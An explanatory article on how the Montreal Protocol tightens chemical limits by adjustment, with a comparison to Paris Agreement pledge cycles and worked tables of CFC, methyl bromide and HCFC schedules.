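# Built-in tightening in environmental treaties: Montreal Protocol adjustments, Paris pledge cycles and AI safety commitments

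## What counts as built-in tightening, and what do the two treaties control?

An agreement has built-in tightening if it starts with modest obligations and contains a procedure for making them stricter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows its members to jointly lower a limit for everyone. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. The comparison is also relevant to artificial intelligence developers, who publish safety frameworks (policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) and have to decide how those commitments should change as the technology does.

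### Why treaties start weak and change slowly

A government that wants a strict treaty often settles for a loose one, because a treaty has no force until enough states ratify it. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament, and a state or regional body, such as the European Union, that has given this consent is called a party. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990), required at least eleven ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. States with a little over a third of that consumption could therefore have kept the Protocol from taking effect, so its negotiators had to write something the large consumers would ratify. The *Paris Agreement*, published by the UNFCCC (the parent climate convention),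 required 55 parties with 55 per cent of global emissions.

The Paris Agreement's broad participation came with weak first pledges. In a legal introduction to the agreement, the United Nations credits its mixed design with virtually universal acceptance, but adds that those pledges did not put the world on a path to the agreement's temperature goals. The parties acknowledged the gap in the decision that adopted the agreement.

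Uncertainty is another reason to start with modest commitments. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, explains in its *20 Questions: 2010 Update* that the parties strengthened the Montreal Protocol as the science of ozone loss became more certain after 1987 and as substitutes came onto the market. In 1987 a government could not be sure that its refrigerator makers would manage without the old gases, so it was easier to promise to halve their use than to end it.

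Even the halving was contentious. In a negotiating draft from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, the deadline still stands in brackets, at either eight or ten years after entry into force. The final date, 1 July 1998, came nine and a half years after. Both versions also let the parties call the step off by a two-thirds vote. In the draft, that majority had to represent half of global consumption; in the final text, two-thirds of the parties' own consumption. (The final version is the harder one to meet only if the parties account for more than three-quarters of the world total.)

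Strengthening a treaty later normally means amending it, which requires consent again. The general rule, in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it. East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), reprinted the article. The ozone treaties follow this rule. Article 9 of their framework treaty, which the Centre for International Law reproduces as *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, sets out the procedure. A party proposes a change, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before a meeting. The parties seek consensus and, if they fail, adopt an amendment to a protocol by a two-thirds vote. Unless the parties have provided otherwise, the amendment takes effect ninety days after two-thirds of them have ratified it, and only among those that have.

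Some parties take many years to join an amendment. An undated table from Taiwan's National Development Council puts 193 of the Montreal Protocol's 197 parties in the Beijing Amendment of 1999. The table probably dates from after 2010, when NOAA counted only 196 ratifications of the Protocol itself, which would mean four parties were still outside the amendment more than a decade after its adoption. All 197 had joined by December 2014, according to the council's *Status of Ratification* (2014). Until then, parties to the same treaty had different duties. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes this fragmentation as a general risk, because more and more treaties contain amendment procedures and drafters usually make them flexible to avoid overriding anyone's consent.

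### The gases, and how parties count them

Ozone in the upper atmosphere screens out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that industry relied on for refrigeration, insulating foam and solvents. NOAA explains that they barely react in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up intact and release all their chlorine in the ozone layer. Halons, a related family used in fire-fighting equipment, contain bromine, which destroys ozone as chlorine does.

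Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were the interim replacement for CFCs. Their hydrogen makes them break down mostly at lower altitudes, and NOAA rates them 88 to 98 per cent less effective at depleting ozone than CFC-12, a common refrigerant. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do not deplete ozone, but many of them, like many CFCs and HCFCs, warm the climate strongly. The Protocol did not cover HFCs when NOAA wrote in 2010; the Kigali Amendment of 2016 added them.

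The Protocol limits how much of a gas a country produces and how much it consumes. Consumption has a technical meaning here:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A party multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage per tonne relative to CFC-11, and adds the results. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8), imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (1.0) and exports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Its weighted production is 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000, and its consumption is 14,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 13,000. If its consumption limit is then halved to 6,500, the country can choose which CFCs to cut. It can't offset CFCs against halons, because the Protocol puts them in separate groups. For HFCs, the weights are global warming potentials, and the total is in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent.

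Customs offices and a few chemical plants can supply these numbers, so nobody has to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. The drawback is that emissions can continue after consumption reaches zero, because gas already inside old equipment counts as consumed but may escape years later.

Every percentage limit also needs a baseline, the past level from which parties measure the cut. For the original CFCs and halons it was 1986. For HCFCs in developed countries, it is a country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its CFC consumption that year, according to the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which incorporates changes up to 2018. The CFC addition made the baseline more generous and left room for firms that were still moving from CFCs to HCFCs.

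The Protocol sets separate terms for developing countries with low consumption, known as Article 5 parties. Under the 1987 text, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per head could delay each step by ten years, provided it stayed under that figure. Its baseline was the lower of 0.3 kilograms per head and its average consumption in 1995–1997. Those years were still ahead, so a country could raise its baseline by consuming more during them. Later versions of the Protocol added funding and acknowledged that these parties' ability to comply would depend on it.

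### The deals of 1987 and 2015

The original Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, but not HCFCs. Developed countries had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. They had to freeze halon consumption from 1992 but not cut it. Production limits followed the same steps, with an extra allowance of 10 to 15 per cent of 1986 output, partly to supply Article 5 parties. The parties also agreed to stop importing the controlled substances from countries outside the Protocol within a year of its entry into force, which gave those countries a commercial reason to join. The preamble named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective, but the operative articles required much less.

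The Paris deal sets a collective goal but no common limit. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a series of NDCs, but it picks the target itself. Many governments had sent in intended pledges before the final negotiations ended, and the decision adopting the agreement welcomed them (UNFCCC, 2015). Lawyers call this design pledge and review, since the other parties can examine a pledge but cannot change it. The compliance committee is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" under its founding article. A party may leave on a year's notice once it has been in for three years. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) records that the United States most recently gave notice on 27 January 2025.

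### Four devices for tightening

People use words like "ratchet" for several different things, and it helps to keep four devices apart.

A scheduled cut is a stricter limit whose size and date the agreement sets in advance. Governments negotiate it once, at the start, and it takes effect without a further decision. A scheduled review sets only the date by which parties must reconsider the limits, and they may leave them unchanged. A no-backsliding rule forbids replacing a commitment with a weaker one, but if it requires nothing more, a party could comply indefinitely by repeating the same commitment. A power to tighten by vote allows a sufficiently large majority to lower a limit for all parties, including those that voted against it.

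| Device | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cut | Yes. In 1987: CFCs to 80%, then 50%, of the 1986 level | No common cut; a party may put one in its own pledge |
| Scheduled review | Yes. Assessments from 1990, at least every four years | Yes. A global stocktake of collective progress from 2023, every five years |
| No-backsliding rule | No | In wording: each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, but nobody can reject one that falls short |
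| Power to tighten by vote | Yes, for chemicals already under control | No |

Tightening by vote is the unusual mechanism. Under the Montreal Protocol, such a decision is called an adjustment. It changes the limits or dates for a chemical the Protocol already controls, and it binds every party without new ratification. Under tacit acceptance, by contrast, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. The ozone convention has a procedure of that kind for technical annexes, and a party that objects in writing within six months is not bound by the change. A party outvoted on an adjustment cannot opt out this way. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the innovations in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from the principle that states are bound only by what they accept. On that view, a state that ratified the Montreal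 Protocol agreed in advance to the later votes.

The Protocol's lack of a no-backsliding rule has had small practical effects. An older consolidated text at the University of Oslo allowed developed countries to consume HCFCs at 0.5 per cent of their baseline between 2020 and 2030, solely to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The 2018 text keeps the 0.5 per cent limit but also permits use in fire protection, rocket-engine manufacture and treatments for burns. Over the same period, the parties also tightened the treaty by cutting the limit for 2010 from 35 to 25 per cent of the baseline.

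The Montreal Protocol schedules assessments of its control measures, but the parties have chosen freely each time whether to tighten them. Article 6 requires the parties to review the measures at least every four years with the help of expert panels, whereas Article 2(9) provides that they "may decide whether" to go further. The Centre for International Law text lists seven meetings that adopted adjustments between 1990 and 2018. Five of them fell in the first ten years, followed by gaps of almost eight years and then eleven, although assessments continued to fall due. The Paris Agreement similarly sets when governments submit their pledges but lets them decide the size.

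On this reading, a scheduled cut and a scheduled review differ in practice mainly in what happens when governments cannot agree. The 50 per cent step for CFCs was due to apply unless a large majority voted to stop it, so deadlock would have produced the stricter limit. Under the adjustment procedure, deadlock leaves the old limit in place. Deadlock cannot arise over Paris targets, because each government sets its own.

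### How to tell whether tightening worked

A stricter text by itself is weak evidence of success. Three questions apply to each case below: did the binding requirement become stricter, did behaviour then change, and would it have changed anyway?

The Montreal Protocol's requirements are easy to identify because its limits are numbers with dates. The Paris Agreement's binding duties are mostly procedural, so a government can submit a much more ambitious target without changing its legal obligations. Changes in pledges must therefore be distinguished from changes in the law.

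Behaviour means tonnes of gas produced or emitted. NOAA reports that human emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, fell by more than 80 per cent between 1988 and 2010.

The hardest question is whether that would have happened anyway, because nobody has observed a world without the Protocol. NOAA modelled such a world, assuming that emissions would have grown by about 3 per cent a year. In that model, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere reached nearly ten times its 1980 value by the mid-2050s. The 1987 terms, even with the changes the parties made in London in 1990, would only have slowed the rise. The projections turn downward once they include the parties' 1992 decisions in Copenhagen.

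That is good evidence that the original deal was too weak and that later tightening mattered, but weaker evidence about the effect of the adjustment procedure. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and according to the Protocol's preamble, some countries had begun to control CFC emissions before 1987, so part of the decline might have come without a treaty. NOAA's scenarios also combine adjustments with amendments from the same meetings, and the amendments went through ordinary ratification.

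## How can the Montreal Protocol tighten limits without new ratification?

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets out the procedure for adjustments in four subparagraphs, which cover what the parties may change, how much notice they get, how they decide, and when the decision binds them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the 1987 voting rule beside its 1990 replacement.

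### From an assessment to a binding limit

The procedure starts with an assessment, which Article 6 requires every four years. The parties use it to decide whether to change a limit, by how much and from what date. Article 2(9) doesn't specify how recent the assessment must be, so the parties can act between assessments. In the 1990s they adopted adjustments every two or three years.

The secretariat must send any proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. That gives ministries time to consult the companies that make or use the chemical. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. They may vote only "as a last resort", and the proposal then needs a two-thirds majority that also meets a further test.

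After the parties adopt an adjustment, the depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official text) notifies every party. The adjustment binds all of them six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date. The depositary's notice of one such decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), gives the dates. The parties adopted the changes in Vienna on 7 December 1995, the Secretary-General sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August. For methyl bromide, a pesticide that depletes ozone, the parties set a later date, 1 January 1997. Including the six months' notice required before adoption, most of the changes took about fourteen months to go from proposal to legal force.

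The companies usually have longer than that, because an adjustment sets limits for future years. For example, the steps the parties set for methyl bromide in Vienna were due in 2001, 2005 and 2010.

### What the assessment panels do

Expert panels prepare the assessments. The parties set up four panels at their first meeting, in 1989, and later merged two of them, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists the remaining three as the Scientific Assessment Panel, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The first covers the state of the ozone layer, the second covers the damage from extra ultraviolet radiation, and the third covers whether substitutes work, what they cost and how soon industry could adopt them.

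Article 6 lets the parties choose the panels' members, requiring only that they be experts qualified in the relevant fields. Industry specialists have served alongside government and university scientists, which gave companies some influence over what the parties considered feasible. In *Montreal Protocol at 30*, Birmpili (2018), then head of the Ozone Secretariat, describes the panels' reviews as continuous and credits them with giving governments the information they needed to strengthen the treaty.

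Besides the large periodic reports, the panels answer narrower questions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described one example in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). In February 2003 the United States asked for permission to keep using about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen purposes after the ban on it took effect. The technology panel and a specialist committee on methyl bromide evaluated this and other countries' requests and made a recommendation to the treaty's member governments, which made the decision.

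### Who could block an adjustment?

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of all parties' total consumption of controlled substances. The parties replaced the consumption test in 1990. According to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, the two-thirds must now include separate majorities of the Article 5 parties and of the other parties present and voting.

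The 1987 rule protected large consumers. Suppose that sixty parties vote, forty of them developing countries, and that three developed countries account for 55 per cent of consumption. Under the 1987 rule, those three could defeat a proposal that the other fifty-seven supported. Under the 1990 rule, they would need seven more developed countries to vote with them to deny the proposal a majority among the twenty developed countries. DeSombre therefore reads the change as making it easier for the parties to act without the consent of some important states.

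The new rule gave developing countries a veto whatever their share of the votes, which mattered most when that share was small. If they cast forty of sixty votes, twenty-one of them could already block a proposal under the old rule by denying it two-thirds, and the new rule lowered that number only to twenty. If they cast twenty of sixty, the forty developed countries could impose a limit under the old rule even if every developing country opposed it. Under the new rule, ten developing countries could stop them. The same amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance.

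The thresholds apply only to parties that attend and vote, so they are lower than they look. Under the rules of procedure in UNEP's 2003 handbook, a meeting can take decisions when two-thirds of the parties are present, and abstentions do not count as votes. Birmpili counted 197 parties in 2018, which makes the quorum 132. If all 132 voted, 88 votes could bind all 197 parties, provided that they included majorities of both groups. An outvoted government can avoid being bound only by withdrawing from the Protocol.

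It is unclear whether the parties have ever voted on an adjustment. The depositary's notice of the 1995 adjustments records their adoption but gives no tally, so the parties could have adopted them by consensus or by vote. Their conduct in a related dispute suggests that they prefer to keep negotiating rather than vote. According to the D.C. Circuit, they deadlocked in November 2003 over the methyl bromide exemptions for 2005. These exemptions were ordinary decisions, for which the rules of procedure appear to have allowed a two-thirds vote. The parties instead called an extraordinary meeting for the following March and reached agreement there.

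A power to vote could matter even if nobody used it, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to trade its consent for a concession before the vote. This effect is plausible but would be hard to detect, since the outcome would look like any other consensus.

### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment can change limits and dates. It can also correct the figure for how much damage a chemical does per tonne, and the Kigali Amendment extended that power to the warming potentials used for HFCs. The parties need an amendment to add a chemical, create a fund or change the voting rule. According to Birmpili, amendments brought new gases under control, and adjustments then sped up their phase-out.

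The original 1987 text was less clear about whether adding a chemical required ratification. It applied the ordinary amendment procedure to new chemicals, but a further sentence provided that a decision to add one "shall become effective" if two-thirds of the parties present and voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence, which, read alone, might have allowed a vote to add a chemical without ratification.

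Methyl bromide went through both procedures. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 put it on the list of controlled substances, and adjustments in 1995 and 1997 then tightened its schedule. (The D.C. Circuit states in a footnote that the current article on methyl bromide was a 1997 addition by adjustment. The article itself was older, since the 1995 adjustments had already rewritten it.)

Adjustments can add new provisions as well as bring dates forward. In 1995 the parties used one to insert new paragraphs into Article 5 with control dates for developing countries. They had already given themselves this power in a clause of the amended Protocol.

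The parties also adopted an amendment at four of the first five meetings where they adopted adjustments. UNEP's 2003 handbook gives the dates when the adjustments and amendments took effect. The intervals below are counted from the last day of the meeting and rounded to the nearest month.

| Meeting | Adjustments in force, for all parties | Amendment in force, for parties that had ratified it |
|---|---|---|
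| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 23 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (8 months) | None adopted |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) |

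Pairing adjustments with amendments let governments tighten limits on already controlled chemicals within a year while the slower process began for new ones. The table understates the difference because an amendment can enter into force with few members, as the Copenhagen Amendment could with only twenty ratifications. By DeSombre's count, 170 states were party to the Protocol by September 1999, but only 136 had joined the London Amendment, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment and 24 the Montreal Amendment.

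Governments have put much effort into closing these gaps. A UNEP index of decisions has an entry on the ratification or status of the amendments for 31 of the 35 meetings from the third, in 1991, to the thirty-seventh. Adjustments don't require this effort because they don't need to be ratified.

Ratification still matters for adjustments because "binding on all parties" means all parties that have accepted controls on the chemical concerned. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments made at Copenhagen in 1992 to Articles 2C, 2D and 2E, which cover other CFCs and two chlorinated solvents. The London Amendment had added those articles to the Protocol, and only 65 parties had ratified the amendment by the end of July 1993. The other parties had no limits on these chemicals under the Protocol, so the faster schedule did not bind them.

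A government could therefore avoid all future adjustments for a chemical by declining to ratify the amendment that added it. The London Amendment discouraged this with trade restrictions. Under its trade rules, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance. Parties to the amendment had to ban imports of the chemical from that state, and later exports to it, unless a meeting of the parties found that the state was complying with the controls anyway.

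The new voting rule was part of the London Amendment, which had been in force for three months when the parties met in Copenhagen. The amendment applied only to the states that had ratified it, and the 1987 rule still bound the others. A proposal that satisfied both rules would have avoided any dispute over which one applied.

### Does an adjustment change the law inside a country?

An adjustment binds states under international law, but chemical companies have to follow domestic law, and governments differ in how they connect the two. In the United States, the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, provides the link. The D.C. Circuit notes that the Act counts an adjustment as part of the Montreal Protocol once the parties have adopted it, but an amendment only once it is in force. An adjustment therefore becomes part of the Act's definition of the Protocol without a Senate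 vote, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still has to turn it into rules for companies.

Congress can also restrict that link, as it did for methyl bromide. After the parties adopted the 1997 adjustment, which required developed countries to end production and consumption by 2005, Congress told the EPA to issue a matching schedule that was no more stringent than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records that the parties adjusted the methyl bromide controls again at their eleventh meeting, in 1999. As worded, the statute stopped the EPA from using this provision to impose any stricter limits the parties agreed after the cut-off date. The United States could therefore be obliged under the Protocol to make a cut that the EPA could not order under that provision.

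The best-known American case on the Protocol concerned exemptions. The methyl bromide ban exempts production that the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agree are critical, such as fumigating soil before planting when farmers have no workable substitute. For 2005, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses in the United States. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and expected the other 1,283 tonnes to come from existing stocks. Their decisions also called on each government to take stocks into account and to permit new production only after all feasible steps had been taken to minimise use.

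The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not disclose the size of the national stockpile, although the court found signs that it was at least as large as the year's critical-use allocation. The agency also let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule violated the parties' decisions. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal cases of skin cancer.

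The court first dismissed the case because NRDC's members faced too small a risk to sue. On rehearing in August 2006, it reversed that finding but ruled against NRDC on the merits. It held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The judges regarded the exemption clause as an agreement to agree later. They noted that the other parties had met after the EPA's rule took effect and had neither started non-compliance proceedings nor criticised the United States. This suggested to the court that the commitment was political and that governments would enforce it through negotiation. In January 2008, the same court rejected a challenge to the EPA's 2007 rule, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm that represented the chemical industry in the case.

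Neither side in the 2006 case claimed that the decisions were adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable. The textual argument for enforcement is stronger for adjustments than for exemption decisions. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on all parties, whereas the court found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that the exemption decisions bound domestic courts. Congress also named adjustments in its definition of the Protocol and did not mention other decisions.

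The court's constitutional concern, however, would also apply to an adjustment that changed companies' duties automatically. The judges reasoned that if the parties' decisions were enforceable as federal law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. This part of the ruling attracted the most attention from legal commentators at the time, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. The judges avoided the constitutional question in 2006 by reading the exemption decisions as political commitments. It would be harder to read an adjustment that way, because Congress expressly included adjustments in the statute.

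## How much did the Montreal adjustments tighten the limits?

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The first two rounds cut the CFCs a developed country could consume from 1994 to 2005 by 93 per cent, compared with the 1987 terms. Later rounds shortened the phase-out schedules for methyl bromide and HCFCs. The latest, in 2018, slightly loosened the limits by allowing more uses of HCFCs.

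### The seven rounds

The new limits in the table come from the text of each adjustment, as published by UNEP. Percentages are relative to each chemical's baseline. They apply to consumption, except in the 1999 rows, where they apply to production. "Developing" means Article 5 parties.

| Meeting | Chemical | Old limit | New limit | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | The five original CFCs | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | Developed; developing ten years later |
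| London, 1990 | Halons | 100% from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | Developed; developing ten years later |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | The five original CFCs | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Developed |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 | Developed |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 | Developed, if party to the London Amendment |
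| Copenhagen, 1992 | Methyl chloroform | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 1996 | Developed, if party to the London Amendment |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs | Cap includes 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption | Cap includes 2.8% | Developed |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs | None | Freeze from 2016 at the 2015 level, zero from 2040 | Developing |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide | 100% from 1995 | 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | Developed |
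| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide | None | Freeze from 2002 at the 1995–98 average | Developing |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide | 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 | Developed |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide | Freeze from 2002 | Also 80% from 2005, zero from 2015 | Developing |
| Beijing, 1999 | CFCs and halons made for developing countries' basic needs | Up to 15% of 1986 output a year, with no end date | Falling steps, zero from 2010 | Producers, mainly developed |
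| Beijing, 1999 | Methyl bromide made for the same purpose | Up to 15% of 1991 output a year, with no end date | 80% of the 1995–98 average from 2005, zero from 2015 | Producers, mainly developed |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | 35% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020, zero from 2030 | 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 except 0.5% for servicing until 2030 | Developed |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | Freeze from 2016 at the 2015 level, zero from 2040 | Freeze from 2013 at the 2009–10 average, 90% from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, zero from 2030 except an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 | Developing |
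| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs | The 0.5% and 2.5% allowances cover only cooling equipment | Same allowances, three more uses, and possible essential-use exemptions | Both |

Popular accounts often credit amendments with much of the tightening that the parties made by adjustment. For instance, the parties used adjustments to phase out CFCs and halons and then to speed up the phase-outs, but EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* attributes the phase-outs to the London Amendment and their acceleration to the Copenhagen Amendment. The parties also set the HCFC phase-out for developing countries by adjustment in Vienna in 1995, and the methyl bromide phase-out dates by adjustment in Vienna and again in Montreal. The same page credits the Montreal Amendment of 1997 with phasing out HCFCs in developing countries and methyl bromide everywhere.

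The amendments added chemicals to the treaty and often set the first schedule of limits for them. The London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, both chlorinated solvents. UNEP's *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)* (1992) sets out a full schedule of HCFC cuts for developed countries, ending at zero in 2030. The amendment also banned hydrobromofluorocarbons, a minor family of bromine compounds, from 1996. It only froze methyl bromide consumption at the 1991 level, so all the later cuts came from adjustments.

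### How much CFC could a developed country consume?

The table shows the limits for a developed country that consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986, the baseline year. Limits in the 1987 schedule changed in July, so the 1998 limit is an annual rate of 80 units for the first half of the year and 50 for the second. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) moved the control periods to calendar years, which makes the other two columns simpler. The last column comes from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

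| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000–2005 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **735** | **245** | **50** |

The London adjustment removed 490 units and the Copenhagen adjustment another 195. For comparison, if the country had increased its consumption by 3 per cent a year from 1986, the rate NOAA assumes for a world without the treaty, it would have used about 1,800 units over the same twelve years.

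London raised the limit in the 1994 row because the parties dropped the cut to 80 per cent due in July 1993 and kept the freeze until the end of 1994. Over those eighteen months the country could consume 150 units instead of 120, but in exchange it lost the right to consume 50 units a year indefinitely. The gap in total permitted consumption between the 1987 terms and London therefore grows by 50 units every year after 2005, whereas the gap between London and Copenhagen stays at 195 units because both schedules end at zero.

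The 1992 Copenhagen text also softened the CFC ban by letting the parties permit whatever production or consumption is necessary for uses they agree are essential. The London text had no such exemption. The 50 units are therefore the total before any exemptions.

A country with CFC factories could make more than it was allowed to consume. The 1992 text let it exceed its production limit each year to meet the basic domestic needs of developing countries, by up to 15 per cent of its 1986 output once the ban began. If it had also produced 100 units in 1986, it could make up to 150 units for this purpose from 1996 to 2005, three times its total consumption allowance for 1994 to 2005. These units didn't count as its own consumption, because the consumption formula subtracts exports.

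The parties closed this gap at Beijing in 1999. They replaced the 15 per cent allowance with a cap equal to each producer's average output for developing countries in 1995–1997. The cap had to fall to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. Developing countries also had to stop consuming CFCs in 2010.

Developing countries never had to follow the faster Copenhagen schedule. The Copenhagen Amendment postponed the decision until the parties had completed a review. The 1995 *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* then let these countries follow the London schedule with a ten-year delay. A developing country with a baseline of 100 units a year could therefore consume a total of 245 units from 2004 to 2015, compared with 50 under the Copenhagen schedule with the same delay.

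UNEP's *Adjustments to Articles 2C, 2D and 2E agreed at the Fourth Meeting* brought forward the bans on two chemicals that the London Amendment had added, carbon tetrachloride by four years and methyl chloroform by nine. The limits on methyl chloroform still tightened more gradually. Its limit for 1995 was 50 per cent of the 1989 level, compared with 15 per cent for carbon tetrachloride.

### Methyl bromide and the HCFC cap

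UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets out how methyl bromide went from a freeze to a ban in two rounds. Under the Copenhagen freeze, a developed country with a 1991 baseline of 100 units could have consumed 1,100 units from 1999 to 2009. The 1995 adjustment reduced this to 750 and the 1997 adjustment to 310. These totals exclude quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which the limits have never covered, and the critical-use exemptions that followed the ban.

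In Vienna the parties also lowered the cap on HCFCs in developed countries. The Copenhagen Amendment had set it with a formula:

cap = 1989 HCFC consumption + 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption

The parties lowered the CFC term in the HCFC cap from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. If a country consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFCs and 300 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential, its cap would fall from 300 + 310 = 610 tonnes to 300 + 280 = 580, a cut of about 5 per cent. The cap of a country that used no HCFCs in 1989 would fall by nearly 10 per cent, because all of it comes from the CFC term.

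The change also reduced the later HCFC limits, because they are percentages of the cap. The country's 2004 limit, at 65 per cent of the cap, fell from about 397 tonnes to 377. The same adjustment restricted the last 0.5 per cent, which developed countries could use between 2020 and 2030, to servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed in 2020.

For developing countries, the 1995 round was the first to set any HCFC limits, and they were loose. Consumption could grow freely through 2015, could not exceed that year's level from 2016, and had to drop to zero in 2040, with no steps in between. A country that expanded its use before 2015 would raise its limit for the next twenty-four years.

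### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

Twelve years later the parties replaced that schedule. According to *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, the agreement came out of six proposals from governments including the United States, Mauritania and Micronesia. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007) moved the developing countries' phase-out from 2040 to 2030 and added interim cuts, which started at 10 per cent in 2015 and were to deepen to 35 per cent from 2020 and 67.5 per cent from 2025.

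The new baseline was average consumption in 2009 and 2010. Suppose that average is 100 units and that, without the decision, consumption would have been the same in 2015. Under the 1995 terms, the country could have consumed 100 units a year from 2016 to 2039, or 2,400 in all. Under the 2007 terms, it gets:

- 360 units from 2016 to 2019
- 325 from 2020 to 2024
- 162.5 from 2025 to 2029
- 25 from 2030 to 2039

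The total is 872.5 units, a cut of 64 per cent. The actual cut was probably larger, because developing countries' HCFC use had been growing. IISD (2008), a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations, describes the adjustments as a response to recent increases in those countries' HCFC production. If the country's consumption would have reached 150 by 2015, the old terms would have allowed 3,600 units, making the cut 76 per cent.

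The earlier baseline reduced countries' incentive to increase their use but did not remove it, because the parties agreed in September 2007, more than a year before the baseline years began, and a country could still increase its use in the meantime.

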